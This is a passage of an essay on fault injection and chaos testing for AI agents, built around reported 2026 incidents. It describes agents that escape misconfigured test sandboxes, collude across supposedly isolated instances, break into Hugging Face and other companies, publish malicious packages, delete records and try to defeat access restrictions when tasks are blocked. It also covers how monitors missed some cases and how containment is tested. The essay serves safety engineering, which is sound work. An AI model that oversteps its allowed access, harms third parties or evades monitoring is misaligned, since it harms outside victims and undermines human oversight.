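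Another option is to study real use. Hsu and Arnesen wrote that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and production. That would at least show which tests to distrust. But the company can't choose which faults occur in real use, serious ones are rare, and by the time one appears in the records it may have hurt somebody. Somebody also has to judge each run without a planted answer to compare it with.

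Fault injection offers a way around the problem. Tools time out every day, so a timeout during an otherwise genuine job gives a model little reason to suspect a test and few hints about what a tester might want. Some benchmarks already include such faults. Woo and colleagues mention MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks on live servers that impose real request limits and return data in mismatched formats, and Gaia2, which gives each tool a random chance of failing.

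Unplanned breakdowns can be revealing. UK AISI accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model was still in a test, but nobody had designed the fault as a trap.

A lost reply is easier to disguise as a real fault than a false value, which has to agree with everything else the agent can look up. If one tool gives India's population as 1.21 billion and the next gives 1.43 billion, a model may suspect that it is being tested, as well as that the data is wrong. So plausible wrong data, the kind of fault that agents handle worst, is also the hardest to pass off as an accident. Hsu and Arnesen's method could show how much this matters by comparing what agents do after an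 injected fault with what they do after the same fault in real use.

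## Can faults be injected into AI agents safely?

An agent is less likely to detect a test run during a real job, but it can also do real harm there. Netflix could experiment on paying customers because ChAP exposed few of them to the fault and stopped quickly, and viewers could press play again once the fault was gone. These protections are much weaker for an agent that can send money, delete files or reach other people's systems.

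### Why stopping the run is not enough

Netflix can limit the harm from an experiment by limiting the number of viewers in it, because each viewer can lose only their own video. But a single agent run can affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which a Claude model published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company that the model had no information about.

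The repository's own security system removed the package after about an hour. By then the model had used login details collected from the security company to get further into the company's systems, and removing the package did not reverse that. Stopping an agent prevents its next action but does not return money it has already sent, and files it has deleted can be restored only if somebody kept a copy.

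The effects of an injected fault can also outlast the fault. If a lost reply makes an agent pay twice, removing the fault does not return the money. A service may act on a request after the request has timed out, as in Li's tests, so an action can happen even after somebody has stopped the agent that requested it.

### What the 2026 test incidents showed

The package was one of four cases that Anthropic examined in a September 2026 assessment. All four happened in security tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In another case, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

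In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate and could redact their report, and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

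These were capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and the companies had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Unlike in a chaos experiment, nobody injected the faults on purpose or set up a comparison group, so the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary agent would do something harmful after a timeout. They do show that a test environment can itself contain a dormant fault, and that lesson applies to chaos experiments too.

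Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet found that Claude had broken into real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. If those six were spread evenly among the runs, a person who watched 1,000 runs in full would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in.

A blocked task activated the fault in two of Anthropic's cases. Claude could not reach the fictional target, so it looked elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. A comment on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes the report's estimate that the task was mistakenly impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs in the test.

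This is awkward for chaos engineering because injecting a fault often means blocking a task. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to attack anything. But OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a training run in May in which an agent's only task was to complete a spreadsheet. The agent could not open the linked files without internet access, so it tried to break through the restriction that blocked it.

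In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asked its partners to confirm that every test is solvable. A chaos engineer cannot always confirm this, since the right response to a permanent fault may be to give up and explain why. The engineer can at least give the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck. In one of Anthropic's four cases, the model broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

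### Noticing the problem in time

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a security test whose agents were passing messages through a shared service. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The service broke down on 4 July, and engineers took it offline and repaired the weaknesses they had found. They resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the public internet through another weakness. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July.

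Testers of agents have no metric, comparable to Netflix's video starts, that would fall when an agent breaks into another company. The victims may not notice either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. These two steps could take an hour, about as long as the malicious package was public. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given kind, and a system to end a test if nobody answers the alarm.

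Both companies have checked whether their new monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI estimates that its monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its cases. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the package because it classified the systems as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. The companies already understood these incidents, so the checks probably overstate how well the monitors would work on new ones.

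### Testing the test environment

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment, while people watch closely. Such a test resembles a chaos experiment on the containment. OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

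Anthropic also changed how its prompts describe boundaries. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false and can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

A team should also test the agent's off switch, since it can contain a dormant fault, as Cloudflare discovered. The test should check that the switch stops every copy of the agent, cancels its passwords and deals with any requests still waiting to run.

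### What each kind of test gives up

Teams can choose among several test environments. The safer ones generally leave out more of what might go wrong in real use.

| Environment | What the test gives up | How it could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Realistic replies | Somebody forgets to replace a real tool |
| Copy of a live system | Real customers and outside companies | The copy still has live passwords or connections |
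| Recorded traffic | Replies to anything new the agent tries | New calls go to the real tools |
| Read-only trial | Faults in payments, deletions and other changes | The agent leaks private data |
| Small live trial with reversible actions | Actions that nobody can undo | An action turns out to be permanent |

Simulated tools are the best choice for testing dangerous behaviour. Anthropic trained a model to cheat, then tested it with another language model imitating every tool. The cheating model attacked outside companies that existed only in the simulation. Results from simulations are hard to apply to real use, however. When Anthropic simulated the situation that led to the malicious package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% doesn't show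 what they would do if they believed the victims were real.

An ordinary program can also imitate the tools. AWS offers a free emulator that runs on a developer's machine and imitates nearly all of its cloud services. It is probably more consistent than a language model, but it won't imitate a customer's bank or an airline.

Testing on a copy of a live system restores some of the realism. For safety, the copy's tools should block contact with any outside address, even one that looks like part of the test. This would have protected the company that shared a name with Anthropic's fictional target.

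Recorded traffic works well for Huawei's Cast because ordinary programs mostly make the same calls each time, but after a fault, an agent may make a call that is not in the recording. AgentCheck then passes the call to the real tool, which is fine for looking up a population figure but dangerous for a bank transfer. A safer version would end the run instead, though the tester would not see how the agent recovers.

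Read-only trials can still test how agents handle plausible wrong data, which gives them the most trouble, because a tester can inject it into search results or an account balance. But these trials can't show whether an agent pays twice after losing a reply. Banks already face a similar choice about whether to limit customers' own agents to read-only access. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had proposed read-only access as an "interim step".

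In a small live trial, the agent can put a seat on hold, move a file to a recoverable folder or pay one of the company's own accounts. The tools have to enforce the limits, since an agent may ignore an instruction. Suppose the payment service blocks any run from spending more than €50. An experiment with 190 runs in each of two groups can then lose at most 380 × €50 = €19,000. That maximum covers only money spent through the service. A spending limit would not have stopped Mythos 5 from using fake accounts to pressure a real developer during the UK AISI test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

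A team can test different faults in different environments. It could inject a timeout into a live flight search, where the worst result is probably a wasted minute, and test lost payment replies only with simulated tools.

### AWS's guidance

AWS's 2026 guidance for agents, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, also recommends injecting faults outside production, at least once a month. Before each experiment, the team should write down which fallback it expects to start, how much worse the service may get and how quickly it should recover. Without such criteria, the result is just "an interesting demo". A failed test should block the release of new software. The guidance also recommends game days every three months, in environments that resemble production.

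A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, extends the fault model beyond broken tools and lost messages to changes in the business around the agent, such as a late approval or a change to another team's data format. In these cases, every program may look healthy while the agent produces wrong results. For tests of faults between agents, the page compares a shared test environment, which reveals new problems sooner, with a separate one, which limits the damage.

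This departs from Netflix's principle of experimenting in production, but the departure seems right for agents that can take permanent actions. However, AWS gives no evidence that monthly tests are frequent enough, and several of the tools it recommends are its own products. Moving a test out of production also doesn't guarantee safety, since Anthropic's tests were never meant to touch a live system.

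### Who has rehearsed an AI system's own failure?

Very little has been published about exercises in which staff must stop a misbehaving AI system and repair the damage. Most published exercises are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis without touching any equipment, and many are about criminals.

On 13 June 2024, the US agency CISA ran the American government's first exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts took part, including people from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS and Palantir, according to Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together*. The scenario included AI-assisted phishing and an employee tricked into downloading a malicious model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. CISA ran a second exercise to test a draft guide for sharing information about such incidents, as described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative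 (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, reported on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer told them.

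The closest match is an exercise by the research organisation RAND about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough. The exercise tested how a government would choose a response, but not whether anyone could carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop exercise with a similar theme, in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

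Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) quotes an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public would react to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

According to Mills, large American banks are making similar plans to protect accounts and stay open, and regulators require scenario planning. It is less clear whether the banks could stop a faulty AI system. The title of Crosman's (2026) article, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, states the result of a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that American regulators were asking banks whether they could control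 increasingly autonomous systems. Japan's finance minister said that month that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that no date had been announced.

Companies may hold more practical drills in private, and one would not be hard to arrange. Organisers could run a harmless program under an agent's account in a copy of a live system, have it make unauthorised changes, and see how long the staff on call take to notice and stop it. The staff would then have to list everything it had changed, which could be the slowest part. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and the company later had to search about 481 million transcripts for others.
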